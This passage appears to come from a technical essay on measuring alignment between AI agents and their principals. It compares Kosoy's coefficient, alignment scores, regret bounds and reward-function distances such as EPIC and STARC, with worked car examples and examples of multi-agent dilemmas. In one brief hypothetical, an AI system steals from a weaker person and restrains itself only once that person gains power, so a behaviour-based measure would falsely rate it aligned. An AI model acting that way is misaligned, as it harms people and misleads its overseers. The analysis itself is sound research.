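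In the two-car game, both cars take route A in equilibrium. With the second car on A, the first car can give its passenger 2 by taking A or 4 by taking B. It takes A, so its coefficient is (2 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0. With the first car on A, the second car's passenger gets 3 from either route, so the second car's coefficient is 0/0, which is undefined.

Capability is the same fraction, calculated with the agent's own utility. Sourbut and colleagues call a strategy an ε-best response if it gives the agent at least

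min u + (1 − ε)·(max u − min u)

where min u and max u are the lowest and highest utilities the agent could get for itself, given what the others do. The agent's capability is 1 − ε for the smallest ε that satisfies this condition. Solving for 1 − ε gives (u − min u)/(max u − min u), which is Kosoy's formula with u in place of û. At AA the first car has a capability of 1 but a coefficient of 0.

If agent and principal have identical preferences, the zeros and units cancel and the coefficient equals the agent's capability. If their preferences are opposite, the coefficient is one minus the capability. A fully capable agent therefore gets 1 in a common-payoff game and 0 in a constant-sum game, as Turner wanted. But an agent with a capability of 0.5 gets 0.5 in both. The coefficient measures alignment and capability together, so a principal cannot use it to tell whether to fix the agent's goals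 or its planning.

### Rating an action or an agent

One participant in Turner's thread thought that Kosoy had answered a different question. The participant wrote that the coefficient describes how good one action is for the principal, whereas alignment is a property of agents and incentives. People who call an AI system aligned usually mean that it would tend to act in ways that suit them across a wide range of situations, which a single good action does not show.

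One reply, which Kosoy's answer already allowed for, is to assume that the agent plays a best response. The coefficient then depends on the agent's utility function and describes its incentives. In the two-car game, route A is always the best response for both cars. The first car's coefficient is 0 whenever the second car's strategy includes some chance of A, and the second car's is 1 whenever the first car's strategy includes some chance of B. The second car is also the better match by IA score, with 0.90 against the first car's 0.24.

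The assumption makes the coefficient very sensitive to which outcomes are available. If the principal's utilities for three outcomes are 1, 0.9 and 0 and the agent's are 1, 0 and 0.9, the agent's coefficient is 1 when it can choose any of the three, but 0 when the first is unavailable. Their IA score is 0.18 in both cases because it is calculated over the full list of outcomes.

Another reply is to treat everything the agent will ever do as a single game, so that its strategy is its whole program. The participant who raised the objection concluded that asking for a high coefficient would then mean asking for behaviour with high expected utility for the principal. The principal wants this, but the formula adds little to it.

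The formula does add a scale, but that scale is hard to use over a whole program. The worst program an agent could run may be catastrophic, and almost any ordinary program looks good next to a catastrophe. For example, adding the option of driving into the sea, worth −100 to the first passenger, raises the first car's coefficient for taking route A from 0 to 102/104, or 0.98, although the car does exactly what it did before.

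### Choices that make no difference

The coefficient is undefined whenever the agent's choice doesn't affect the principal's expected utility. One participant in the thread suggested setting it to 1 in such cases, since the agent cannot act against the principal's interests. Another preferred to leave it undefined, because the agent is doing both the best and the worst it can. Sourbut and colleagues' definition of capability gives the agent a capability of 1 in the analogous case, where all its strategies are worth the same to it, because the condition then holds with ε = 0.

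The coefficient also doesn't show how much is at stake. If the first car took route B once in a million trips, the second car's coefficient for taking A would be 1 instead of undefined, even though the second car's choice would change its passenger's expected utility by only 0.000006.

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player picks heads or tails with equal probability. The first player's expected payoff is then 0 whatever the second does, so the coefficient is undefined, even though the players are complete opponents.

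Kosoy warned that this happens systematically if one assumes a Nash equilibrium. A player who mixes between options in equilibrium must be indifferent between them. In a zero-sum game, where the payoffs add up to zero, the opponent must then also be indifferent about which one the player picks. Kosoy's remedy is to let the agent choose after seeing the principal's strategy. This works if the second player sees which side the first has shown, because it then always shows the other side and gets 0. Seeing only that the first player intends to choose at random would not help, because every reply would still be worth the same.

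The coefficient can also reach 1 in a zero-sum game. If the second player sees heads and shows heads, it loses 1 and gives its opponent the best outcome it can. Turner took this to mean that a selfless player can be perfectly aligned with its opponent even in a zero-sum game, and that the players are fully misaligned only if they play best responses. Others in the thread asked what a utility function could mean for a player who acts directly against it.

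The answer depends on what the payoffs stand for. If they are dollars, a billionaire may not care about winning them and may prefer to let the other player win. The billionaire's utilities then differ from the payoffs, and the game is not zero-sum. If the payoffs are already utilities, the player who shows heads has preferences opposite to its opponent's and a capability of 0. Both players get a coefficient of 1, but the billionaire will probably keep being generous, while the other player may learn to stop making the mistake.

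### Other proposals and the prisoner's dilemma

Participants in the thread suggested several alternatives. The simplest is the correlation between the two players' payoffs. Turner objected that it is the same in both directions, ignores how the players behave, and gives equal weight to outcomes that no sensible player would bring about. Consider this game, in which the row player's payoff comes first:

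| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Bottom | −50, 50 | 1, 1 |

The row player always does better with Top, and the column player's best response to Top is Right, so both get 2. Each has also done the best it can for the other, so both have a coefficient of 1. The correlation is about −0.999 because of an outcome that the row player will always avoid.

A proposal closer to actual play marks the cells in which each player is making a best response, and counts how many of these preferred cells the players share. Another participant answered with two counterexamples. In one, the players share only half of their preferred cells, but the only equilibrium is the outcome that both like best. In the other, they share all of them:

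| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0.5, 1 |

Here the players want to coordinate but disagree about which option to coordinate on. In one equilibrium, each player has a 2/3 probability of choosing the option that could earn it 1. They fail to coordinate in five cases out of nine, and each gets 1/3 on average, less than it would get by always giving way. A score of 100% seems too high for this game.

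The last alternative compares how two players, Alice and Bob, would rank Bob's options if Alice moved after him and acted in her own interest. The result can change when the players swap roles. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose 1 or 2, Alice gets the sum of the numbers, and Bob gets his number minus hers. A higher number from Bob is better for both of them, so he is perfectly aligned with Alice, but a higher number from Alice is better for her and worse for him, so she is completely misaligned with Bob.

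The proposals give different results for the prisoner's dilemma. In the version below, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

| Proposal | Scale | Result for the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of payoffs | −1 to 1 | −0.8 |
| Shared preferred cells | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Comparison of rankings | −1 to 1 | −1 |
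| Kosoy's coefficient | 0 to 1 | 1 for a cooperator, 0 for a defector |

Only Kosoy's coefficient distinguishes a player who cooperates from one who defects, which was Turner's original example. The participant who proposed comparing rankings saw a danger in measuring behaviour. Suppose an AI system can steal from a person who is too weak to steal back. If the person becomes as powerful as the system, the two face a prisoner's dilemma and may both hold back for strategic reasons. The system would then appear to have become aligned on a measure based on behaviour, although only the person's power had changed. The person is better off only while the balance of power lasts.

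### Different preferences, same behaviour

Players with different preferences can make the same choices, because each player chooses only between its own options. Suppose the second car gains an extra 100 whenever the first car takes route A, so its payoffs for AA, AB, BA and BB change from 3, 2, 6 and 0 to 103, 102, 6 and 0. For the second car, route A is still worth 1 more than route B if the first car takes A, and 6 more if the first car takes B. The second car can't affect whether it gets the extra 100, so it makes the same choices as before, whatever it expects the first car to do. But its IA score with its passenger falls from 0.90 to 0.31, close to the score for unrelated preferences.

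Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number never changes its best responses. Neither does adding a term that depends only on the other players' choices, even if the term differs for each combination of those choices. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) proves that no other rule for changing payoffs outcome by outcome preserves the best responses in every game, or even the set of Nash equilibria.

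In a particular game, a wider range of payoffs may lead to the same choices. The first car would always take route A under any payoffs that made A better against both of the second car's routes, even if those payoffs were not related to its original ones in the way that Tewolde describes.

Preferences over all combinations of mixed strategies leave just one constant free, because they include comparisons between outcomes in which the other players act differently. Best responses contain no such comparisons, so they leave a separate constant free for each combination of the others' choices.

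Adding these constants can turn a game of conflict into a common-payoff game, where both players always get the same payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, we can subtract 2 from each player's payoff whenever the other cooperates and add 1 whenever the other defects. Both players then get 0 for mutual cooperation, 1 if exactly one of them defects, and 2 for mutual defection. Defecting still earns each player 1 more than cooperating, so neither has a reason to behave differently, yet the correlation has risen from −0.8 to 1 and the coefficient of a player who defects has risen from 0 to 1. The share of preferred cells stays at 0.5 because it depends only on best responses, so it fails Turner's requirement that common-payoff games get the highest value. As Tewolde notes, Morris and Ui had already identified all the games that can be turned into common-payoff games in this way. Economists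 call them weighted potential games.

An observer who sees two players defect cannot tell from their choices whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or are happy with the result. Knowing the principal's payoffs would show whether the result is good for the principal, but not what the agent prefers.

Subtracting a separate mean for each choice of the other players would remove these differences from IA. The second car would then score 0.92 with its passenger, with or without the extra 100. This is an improvement if the car can only choose its own route, because the extra 100 then does no harm. But if it could also persuade or pay the first car to change its route, the extra 100 would give it a strong reason to keep the first car on route A, even though its own passenger does best when the first car takes B. A measure based on choices in one game would not detect this conflict.

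### Alignment as a limit on regret

A choice-based definition can cover a whole range of situations if it applies to the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each state it may face. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call a robot's policy aligned with a human to within a margin ε if, for every state s,

V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

V\*(s) is the highest value that any policy could achieve for the human from state s, and V(s) is the value that the robot's policy achieves. The difference is the human's regret, and alignment is exact if this regret is zero in every state. Because the limit on regret applies to every state, good results in common situations cannot make up for bad ones in rare situations.

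To apply this to the two cars, we treat the other car's route as the state. If the second car takes A, the first car's choice of A leaves its passenger 2 worse off than B would. If the second car takes B, choosing A leaves the passenger no worse off. The first car is therefore aligned to within a margin of 2, but not to within any smaller margin. The second car's choice of A is never worse for its passenger than B, so the second car is exactly aligned, although its IA score is only 0.90.

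Kosoy's coefficient equals 1 minus the ratio of the regret to the range between the best and worst results the agent could achieve. Using regret without dividing by the range has two advantages. A choice that makes no difference has a regret of zero instead of an undefined score, and a terrible option that the agent never takes doesn't change the regret. For example, the first car's regret would still be 2 if it could also drive into the sea. The disadvantage is that regret depends on the unit of the principal's utility. Doubling a passenger's payoffs doubles the regret, so a margin of 2 means little unless we know how much 2 is worth to that passenger.

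A robot may have several optimal policies, and the human doesn't know which of them it will follow. Brown and colleagues therefore count a robot that maximises its own reward function as exactly aligned if all of its optimal policies are also optimal for the human. The human's optimal policies need not all be optimal for the robot. Suppose the human's utilities for three outcomes are 1, 1 and 0, and the robot's are 1, 0 and 0. The robot will choose the first outcome, which is one of the human's favourites, so it is exactly aligned. If the two swap utilities, the robot is no longer exactly aligned, because it may choose the second outcome, which is now worth nothing to the human. IA is 0.5 in both cases because it is based on a distance, which is the same in both directions.

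This condition also excludes a robot whose reward is always zero. Every policy is optimal for such a robot, including harmful ones. Watching it behave well would prove little, since it has no reason to continue.

The definition is hard to check because it covers every state, and a tester can observe only some of them. Brown and colleagues point out that a tester cannot verify exact alignment by asking only which actions the robot would take, and that even an approximate test may need several questions about every state. For most of their results, they therefore assume that the robot maximises some reward function. A tester who learns that function can work out how the robot would behave in untested states.

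## Comparing reward functions when decisions unfold over time

If an agent maximises a reward function, a principal who knows that function can compare it with one that represents the principal's own preferences. But a reward function assigns numbers to single steps, while the principal cares about the combined result of those steps. Two reward functions can differ on almost every step and still favour exactly the same behaviour, so a distance between them has to ignore more than differences in zero point and scale.

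### A trip with a charging stop

The standard model of decisions that unfold over time is the Markov decision process. In each state, the agent chooses an action. A transition function gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy's value is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

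Suppose a car has to take its passenger from home to the beach, and γ is 0.5. It can drive there directly, with a 20% risk of running low on battery and ending up at a charging station, or it can plan a stop at the station. At the station it either charges fully or tops up. It then drives to the beach, where it stays and receives no further reward.

| Step | Probability | Passenger's reward | Car's reward |
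|---|---|---|---|
| Driving directly, home to beach | 0.8 | 10 | 16 |
| Driving directly, home to station | 0.2 | 0 | 26 |
| Planned stop, home to station | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Full charge, station to beach | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Top-up, station to beach | 1 | 6 | −8 |

The car appears to have nearly the opposite aims. Its highest reward is for running low on the way, and it gets nothing for a full charge. The correlation between the two columns of rewards is −0.52. But the values of the four policies are:

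| Policy | Value to passenger | Value to car |
|---|---|---|
| Drive directly, charge fully if necessary | 9 | 18 |
| Drive directly, top up if necessary | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| Planned stop, full charge | 7 | 14 |
| Planned stop, top-up | 5 | 10 |

Every policy has twice the value under the car's reward function that it has under the passenger's, so both functions rank all policies the same way.

The passenger's value of 9 for the first policy is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 10. The last multiplier is 0.1 because the car reaches the station with probability 0.2 and charges there one step later. These multipliers are discounted visit counts, which measure how often a policy takes each step. They depend on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards. A policy's value is therefore linear in its visit counts, just as a lottery's expected utility is linear in the probabilities of its outcomes.

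### When two reward functions rank all policies alike

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states turns one into the other. This result is the counterpart of the representation theorem for utility.

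Positive scaling changes only the unit, as it does for utility functions.

Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Most of these additions cancel, because the potential that a step adds on entering a state is subtracted again when the agent leaves it. After T steps, the total is

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't affect, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount.

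Designers use shaping to speed up learning, for example by rewarding an agent early for getting closer to its goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the ranking of policies stays the same even if the potential is a poor guide to the goal or changes during training. But if the process ends after finitely many steps, the potential of every final state must be zero. Otherwise the term γ^T·Φ(s_T) remains, and it depends on when the agent finishes. If the trip ended on arrival and the beach had a potential of −20, the value of the passenger's best policy would fall from 9 to 0, while that of a planned stop with a full charge would fall only from 7 to 2, because it arrives later.

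Redistribution changes the rewards for the possible results of an action without changing their average. It can also change the reward for an impossible step in any way.

Applying all three changes to the passenger's rewards produces the car's. Giving the station a potential of 10 adds 5 to the reward for every step into it and subtracts 10 from the reward for every step out of it. Driving directly then earns 10 if the car reaches the beach and 5 if it runs low, an average of 9. Replacing these rewards with 8 and 13 keeps the same average. Doubling all the rewards then gives the car's column.

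### Why more reward functions are equivalent

A policy produces a lottery over histories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. We can treat each history's discounted sum of rewards as its utility. Skalse and Abate show that, as usual, only the zero and unit of these utilities are free if the ranking covers every lottery over histories from a given starting state. The only changes to the rewards that preserve the ranking are then scaling, which changes the unit, and shaping, which changes the zero.

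Redistribution is an additional freedom because policies cannot produce every lottery over histories. No policy lets the car drive directly with a 10% risk of running low, or choose between running low and arriving safely, so a ranking of policies never shows how the car compares those two results. Players in a game who mix independently cannot produce every lottery either, but each can vary its own probabilities freely, and that was enough to determine their utilities. Here the environment sets some of the probabilities, and no policy can change them.

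With three states and two actions, a reward function contains 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 numbers. After removing shaping and redistribution, only three independent numbers remain, one for each state. In general, the count falls from |S|·|A|·|S| to |S|·(|A| − 1), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

### EPIC

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), the distance that Gleave and colleagues tested on the Mirage reward function, was the first to ignore differences in shaping and scale and compare reward functions without training a policy. Researchers had usually evaluated a learned reward function by training an agent on it and watching what the agent did, which takes a lot of computation and cannot distinguish a bad reward function from bad training.

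EPIC removes shaping by averaging. Let m(s) be the average reward for a step that starts in s, with the action and next state drawn at random from fixed distributions, and let M be the average of m(s) over all states. EPIC replaces each reward with

R(s, a, s′) − m(s) + γ·m(s′) − γ·M

A potential that lowers every reward for leaving s by some amount lowers m(s) by the same amount, so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. The term γ·m(s′) cancels the potential's effect at the state where the step ends. The distance is 1 − IA, calculated from the correlation between the two adjusted functions.

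This procedure does not remove redistribution. Suppose all 18 steps have equal weight, the passenger's reward for every impossible step is zero, and the car's rewards for those impossible steps differ from the passenger's only by shaping and doubling. The EPIC distance between the car's reward function and the passenger's is then 0.33, even though both rank all policies the same way.

EPIC can also assign a small distance to two reward functions that rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, we can add the same two terms to the passenger's reward function and to its exact negative: 100 for driving directly and reaching the beach, and −400 for driving directly and running low. The additions average to zero, so the rankings remain opposite, but the EPIC distance between the two functions is only 0.03.

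In EPIC's defence, Gleave and colleagues designed it for cases where the agent may work in an environment with different transitions. If the risk of running low were not 20%, the terms of 100 and −400 would no longer cancel. The last two functions would then agree about many decisions, and the car and its passenger could start to disagree. A distance that ignores the transitions has to allow for such changes.

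Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC has a flaw even on those terms. Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 if a certain action leads to one state, 0.5 if it leads to another, and zero for everything else. A second function swaps the values for the two states. Whatever the transition probabilities, a policy scores higher under both functions the more often it takes that action. The two functions therefore rank all policies the same way in every environment, yet the EPIC distance between them is greater than zero.

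Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret. An agent that plays optimally for one reward function loses at most

16K·‖R‖·D / (1 − γ)

by the other, where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the size of the function that measures the loss. K limits how much more likely any step can be under the two optimal policies than under the weights used to calculate the distance. With equal weights on the car's 18 steps, K can be as large as 18, so the factor multiplying ‖R‖·D can reach 576. Skalse and colleagues object less to the large factor than to ‖R‖. Adding 100 and −400 makes the reward function much larger, but the passenger's best and worst policies remain only 4 apart. The limit is valid but far above anything the passenger could lose.

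Blake Wulfe and colleagues also pointed out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that EPIC's averages include steps unlike any in the data from which a reward function was learned, and that the learned rewards for those steps may be badly wrong. Their distance, DARD, uses the transition function to concentrate on more realistic steps. Skalse and colleagues found that impossible steps can still affect it. In their example, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, so all policies are equally good. Yet two reward functions that differ only on impossible steps have a positive DARD distance.

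### STARC

Skalse and colleagues' own solution is a family of distances called STAndardised Reward Comparison (STARC). Each member canonicalises the two reward functions, normalises them and measures the distance between the results.

To canonicalise is to replace each reward function with a single representative of all those that differ from it by shaping and redistribution. One method fixes any reference policy and lets V(s) be the expected discounted reward from following it from state s onwards. The canonical reward for action a in state s is the average, over possible next states, of

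R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

The advantage of action a in state s is how much higher the expected return is from taking a once and then following the reference policy than from following the reference policy from the start. Because the advantage averages over next states, it doesn't change when reward is redistributed among them without changing the expected reward for each state and action. Potential shaping with a function Φ doesn't change it either, because shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), and the advantage is the difference between them.

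For the trip, suppose the reference policy chooses each action by coin toss. The station is then worth 8 to the passenger, driving directly is worth 8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 = 8.8, and a planned stop is worth 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. Subtracting the average of the last two, 7.4, gives them canonical rewards of 1.4 and −1.4. The table adds a second car, whose rewards are the same as the passenger's except that it gets 10 instead of 2 for a planned stop, perhaps because the station pays its manufacturer.

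| | Drive directly | Planned stop | Full charge | Top-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 1.4 | −1.4 | 2 | −2 |
| Original car | 2.8 | −2.8 | 4 | −4 |
| Car with station bonus | −2.6 | 2.6 | 2 | −2 |

The other two steps are the same as for IA. Normalising by Euclidean length turns the canonical rewards of both the passenger and the original car into 0.41, −0.41, 0.58, −0.58. Half the distance between the passenger's normalised row and the car's is 0 for the original car and 0.69 for the car with the bonus, so the IA scores for the canonical rewards are 1 and 0.31.

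The rules for canonicalising, normalising and measuring can vary. If the reference policy always drives directly and charges fully, the distance for the car with the bonus is 0.66 instead of 0.69. Skalse and Abate's standard version uses the shortest of the equivalent reward functions, which is unique under Euclidean length, so it doesn't require choosing a reference policy.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) says that a standard distance near 0 means two reward functions rank policies in nearly the same order, near 1 means nearly the opposite order, and near 0.5 means the rankings are unrelated. The 0.5 should be 0.71, since unrelated preferences have an IA of 0.29. The car with the bonus is therefore only slightly closer to the passenger than an unrelated agent would be.

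### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if a small distance is enough to ensure low regret in the worst case. Let J₁ and J₂ be the values of policies under two reward functions. Suppose an agent moves from policy π₁ to policy π₂ and this does not lower J₂. Soundness requires a constant U, the same for all reward functions and policies, such that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d

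The left side is the principal's loss, and the bracket on the right is the range between its best and worst policies.

This also covers partly trained agents. The car with the bonus values the planned stop at 15 with a full charge and 13 with a top-up, and driving directly at no more than 9. After full training, it stops and charges fully, so the passenger gets 7 instead of 9, a loss of half the passenger's range of 4. But the car also prefers stopping for a top-up to the policy of driving directly and charging fully. If training moved the car from that policy to stopping for a top-up and then ended, the passenger would get 5 instead of 9, a loss of the entire range.

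A distance is complete if a small distance is also necessary for low regret. This requires a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some pair of policies that meets the same condition causes a loss of at least L·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d. If neither function favours any policy over another, d must be 0.

Every STARC metric is sound and complete. The metrics are sound because discounting limits how far differences in reward can add up, so normalised reward functions that differ little on each step give every policy similar values. The limit on regret then follows as it did for IA.

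The argument for completeness is geometric. Each policy's visit counts are a point in space, and each reward function has a direction in which value rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, an agent can move at right angles to one of them, which leaves that function's value unchanged while the other's falls. The possible loss grows with the angle between the two directions.

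The STARC distance between two reward functions is therefore zero if and only if they rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any two sound and complete distances, there are fixed positive numbers k and K such that the second distance always lies between k and K times the first. They conclude that other distances are unlikely to improve substantially on STARC.

That conclusion depends on the size of the constants. Suppose the car can no longer plan a stop and reaches the station only when its battery runs low, once in a million trips. At home it chooses between two lanes. The car and its passenger agree about the lanes but have opposite preferences about charging. All the canonical rewards are 1 or −1. The distance is 0.71, as if their aims were unrelated, but even in the worst case the passenger loses only about a millionth of its range of possible returns.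 Completeness still holds, but only with a tiny L. A distance that gave less weight to rare states would agree with this one up to constant factors and be far more useful to the passenger.

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures, and eight of the best ten were STARC metrics. One STARC metric, which used Euclidean distance, had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. This supports removing redistribution when the transitions are known. The experiments calculated regret from optimal policies only, so they do not test the stronger guarantee about partial training.

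### When the environment changes

STARC is precise because it uses the environment's transitions, so a distance of zero in one environment guarantees little in another. Suppose the car's battery wears out and the risk of running low rises from 20% to 80%. With a full charge, a planned stop is now worth 7 to the passenger and driving directly is worth 6. For the original car, which had a STARC distance of zero before the change, driving directly is worth 24 and the planned stop only 14. The rankings now differ because of the car's high reward for running low, which made no difference at the old risk.

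Even a slight change in the transitions can make equivalent reward functions differ. Suppose a car's reward function contains an extra 1,000 for reaching the beach directly and −4,000 for running low on the way. These terms average to zero when the risk of running low is 20%, but at 21% they lower the value of driving directly by 50, which outweighs everything else in the example. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that for any change in the transitions, however small, some reward functions that were equivalent before it are at the maximum distance of 1 afterwards.

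A change in the discount factor can do the same, but only if the agent's actions can affect the next state. If the passenger's rewards are shaped with a potential of −1,000 at the station, all policies keep their values at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.51, a planned stop with a full charge is worth 17.1 under the shaped function and driving directly is worth about 11. Under the passenger's original function, driving directly is still better, with a value of 9.02 compared with 7.1 for the stop.

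These results matter most when someone infers a reward function from behaviour in training, because that behaviour may not distinguish between functions that lead to different behaviour later. They are worst cases, though, and depend on large hidden terms that happen to cancel. Skalse and Abate note that redistribution is impossible if rewards may depend only on the state and action, not on the next state. This restriction helps only if the principal's true reward function has that form.

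Skalse and colleagues recommend calculating the distance with the transitions of the environment where the agent will work. Their method needs only samples from that environment, not a full description, but somebody must know which environment it will be. If nobody knows this, EPIC's independence from the transitions is an advantage, because its limit on regret applies to any environment whose likely steps have enough weight. No single distance can be complete for every environment. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, so all policies are equally good and regret is zero however much the reward functions differ.

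### Distances from incomplete data

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses the shortage of data. In its example, a grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but an agent that moves only to neighbouring squares can take fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages then rely on rewards that nobody has observed. The paper's distance, SRRD, adds further averages so that it can work with uneven samples.

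Nyanhongo and colleagues object to STARC because it needs the value function of a reference policy, and calculating one may take about as much work as the policy training that these distances are supposed to avoid. SRRD does not need value functions, but like EPIC, it aims to remove only shaping and scale, so redistribution can still affect the result. In one experiment, they inferred reward functions from agents' behaviour and used the distances to identify which agent each function came from. Under SRRD, functions from the same agent were closer together, and functions from different agents farther apart, than under the earlier distances. This helps with sorting agents but does not show how much a principal would lose by relying on one of them.

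*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes an alignment measure that does not need a second reward function. The measure is based on preference orderings over distributions of histories, such as those that policies produce, so a principal can test a reward function by saying which of two patterns of behaviour is better. The paper proves that shaping does not affect these orderings in processes that never end, and it requires the measure to ignore positive scaling. The distributions must share the same starting states, because shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from the value of each history.

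## Alignment among several agents and principals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines alignment as the problem of getting an individual AI system to act on its principal's values and preferences. The measures so far fit this definition because each compares one agent with one principal. But when several agents affect one another's results, every agent-principal pair can get a perfect score while every principal does badly.

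### Perfectly aligned agents in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two principals each have an agent with exactly the same preferences as their own. Principals and agents have these payoffs:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 0.99, 0.99 | 0, 1 |
| First agent defects | 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

An agent gains 0.01 by defecting, whatever the other does, so two fully capable agents both defect. Each principal then gets 0.01 instead of 0.99, even though IA and capability are 1 for both agents. Sourbut and colleagues use a game of this kind to prove that the principals can lose any fraction of their range less than 1. If mutual cooperation gives each principal 1 − x/2 and mutual defection gives each x/2, the loss is 1 − x, and x can be as small as we like.

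Slightly misaligned agents would serve both principals much better here. Suppose each agent adds 2% of the two principals' total utility to its own principal's utility. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is worth 0.99 + 0.02 × 1.98, or about 1.03, and defecting is worth 1.02. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 0.02 and defecting about 0.01. Both agents therefore cooperate, and each principal gets 0.99, while each agent's IA falls only from 1 to 0.99. But the principals face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose their agents, because neither gains by making this change alone. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets its principal nothing.

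Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how much concern for the group a game requires. They add the players' total payoff, multiplied by a weight, to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest weight that makes a best joint outcome a Nash equilibrium, about 0.01 in this game. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, instead let players give each other shares of their payoffs. They calculate the largest share players can keep while still making each player's part in the best joint outcome a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. If both players give away the same share, each can keep 99% in this game.

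*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends this measure to games that unfold over time. With n players, the level is never below 1/n, because players who keep 1/n of their rewards and divide the rest equally among the others all want to maximise the group's total. Both measures describe how strong the temptation to defect is, but not how much damage defection does, which in this game is almost total even though the temptation is tiny.

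### Collective alignment

Sourbut and colleagues also define collective alignment (CA), which compares each player with the group. Let vᵢ be player i's normalised utility function and mᵢ the size of the original function, meaning the length that normalisation divided by. Player i's share of the total size is sᵢ = mᵢ/(m₁ + … + mₙ). Then

μ = s₁·v₁ + … + sₙ·vₙ

CA = 1 − [s₁·m(μ − v₁) + … + sₙ·m(μ − vₙ)]

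The function μ ranks all lotteries by the players' total utility, so it represents an imaginary player who cares only about the group. CA is one minus the players' average distance from μ, with more weight on players whose utilities vary more.

Both cars in the two-car game have size 3 under the largest-entry norm, so μ is the plain average of their normalised utilities:

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
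| First car | 0 | 1 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Second car | 0 | −1/3 | 1 | −1 |
| μ | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 |

Each car is at most 2/3 away from μ, so CA is 1/3. The mean and root mean square give 0.35. The passengers have a CA of 0.63 by either method, so they agree with each other more than their cars do.

For two players, the formula simplifies to CA = 1 − 2·s₁·s₂·d, where d is the distance between their normalised utility functions. If the utility functions have equal sizes, CA equals the players' IA score. If not, CA, unlike IA, depends on the relative units of their utilities. Halving both cars' payoffs doesn't change CA, but halving only the second car's raises it from 0.33 to 0.41, even though that car's preferences stay the same, because the first car then accounts for more of the total.

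Players with opposite preferences score 0 only if their utility functions are equal in size, so that their payoffs always add up to the same number. If one player's utility function is nine times as large as the other's, CA is 0.64. This makes sense if the units are comparable, since the group's total then depends mostly on the first player. With three or more players, CA can be negative under some norms. For example, if three players each want a different one of three outcomes and are indifferent between the other two, CA is −1/3 under the largest-entry norm and 0 under the root mean square.

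CA is 1 when every player's normalised utility function equals μ, meaning they all have the same preferences. Each player's utility is then a positive multiple of μ plus a constant, so the outcome with the highest μ is best for every player and has the highest total utility. Sourbut and colleagues state that only identical preferences score 1, but CA can also be 1 when some players are indifferent, because an indifferent player has size 0 and therefore no weight. The outcome with the highest μ is still best for everyone, since an indifferent player values all outcomes equally.

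Even a CA of 1 doesn't ensure that the players reach the best outcome. Two drivers who only want to avoid a collision have identical preferences, but they may still fail to settle on the same side of the road.

### Near-perfect agreement and near-total loss

In the prisoner's dilemma above, CA is only 0.29, which would give a principal who calculated it some warning. CA would give no such warning in the traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu devised in 1994. Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* describes an airline that has damaged two travellers' identical antiques. Each traveller claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims match, both get that amount. Otherwise, the traveller who claimed less gets the lower claim plus $2, and the other gets the lower claim minus $2.

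If both claim 100, either could get 101 by claiming 99. If both claim 99, either could get 100 by claiming 98. The same reasoning applies to every pair of equal claims above 2, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2.

Yet the travellers' payoffs never differ by more than $4 and can be as high as $101, so their preferences over outcomes are very similar. Raising the highest allowed claim makes them even more similar. In the table, the loss is how much less each player gets in equilibrium than if both made the highest claim, divided by the difference between a player's best and worst possible payoffs. CA uses the mean and the root mean square.

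| Highest claim | CA | Loss in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 97% |
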